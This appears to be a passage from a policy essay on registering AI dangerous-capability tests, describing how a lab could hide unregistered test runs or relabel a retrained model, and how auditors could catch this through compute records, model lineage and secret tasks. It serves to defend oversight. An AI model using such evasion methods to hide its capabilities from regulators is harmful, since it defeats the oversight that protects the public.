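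A lab could cheat by switching off the reporting or writing its own software. An auditor can look for this in the lab's computing records. If the team that tests for hacking used 9 billion tokens in a quarter and its registered runs account for 6 billion, the other 3 billion would be enough for 60 unregistered runs of 50 million tokens each. If the lab disguised those runs as training or product testing, an employee would probably have to expose them.

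A lab could also hide a bad pilot by training the model a little more, which changes its fingerprint, and registering it as new. Each entry should therefore name the earlier model the lab built on, so that the earlier model's runs stay attached to the new one.

The regulator could also keep some tasks secret and release them to a lab only after it has made an entry in the register. The lab couldn't rehearse on those tasks beforehand, though it could rehearse on similar ones.

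A lab's duty to report should start when its model does something dangerous in any run, whatever the lab calls that run. A lab that sees a working attack in an unregistered pilot has found a dangerous capability, and a weaker test that finds nothing two weeks later shouldn't cancel that finding.
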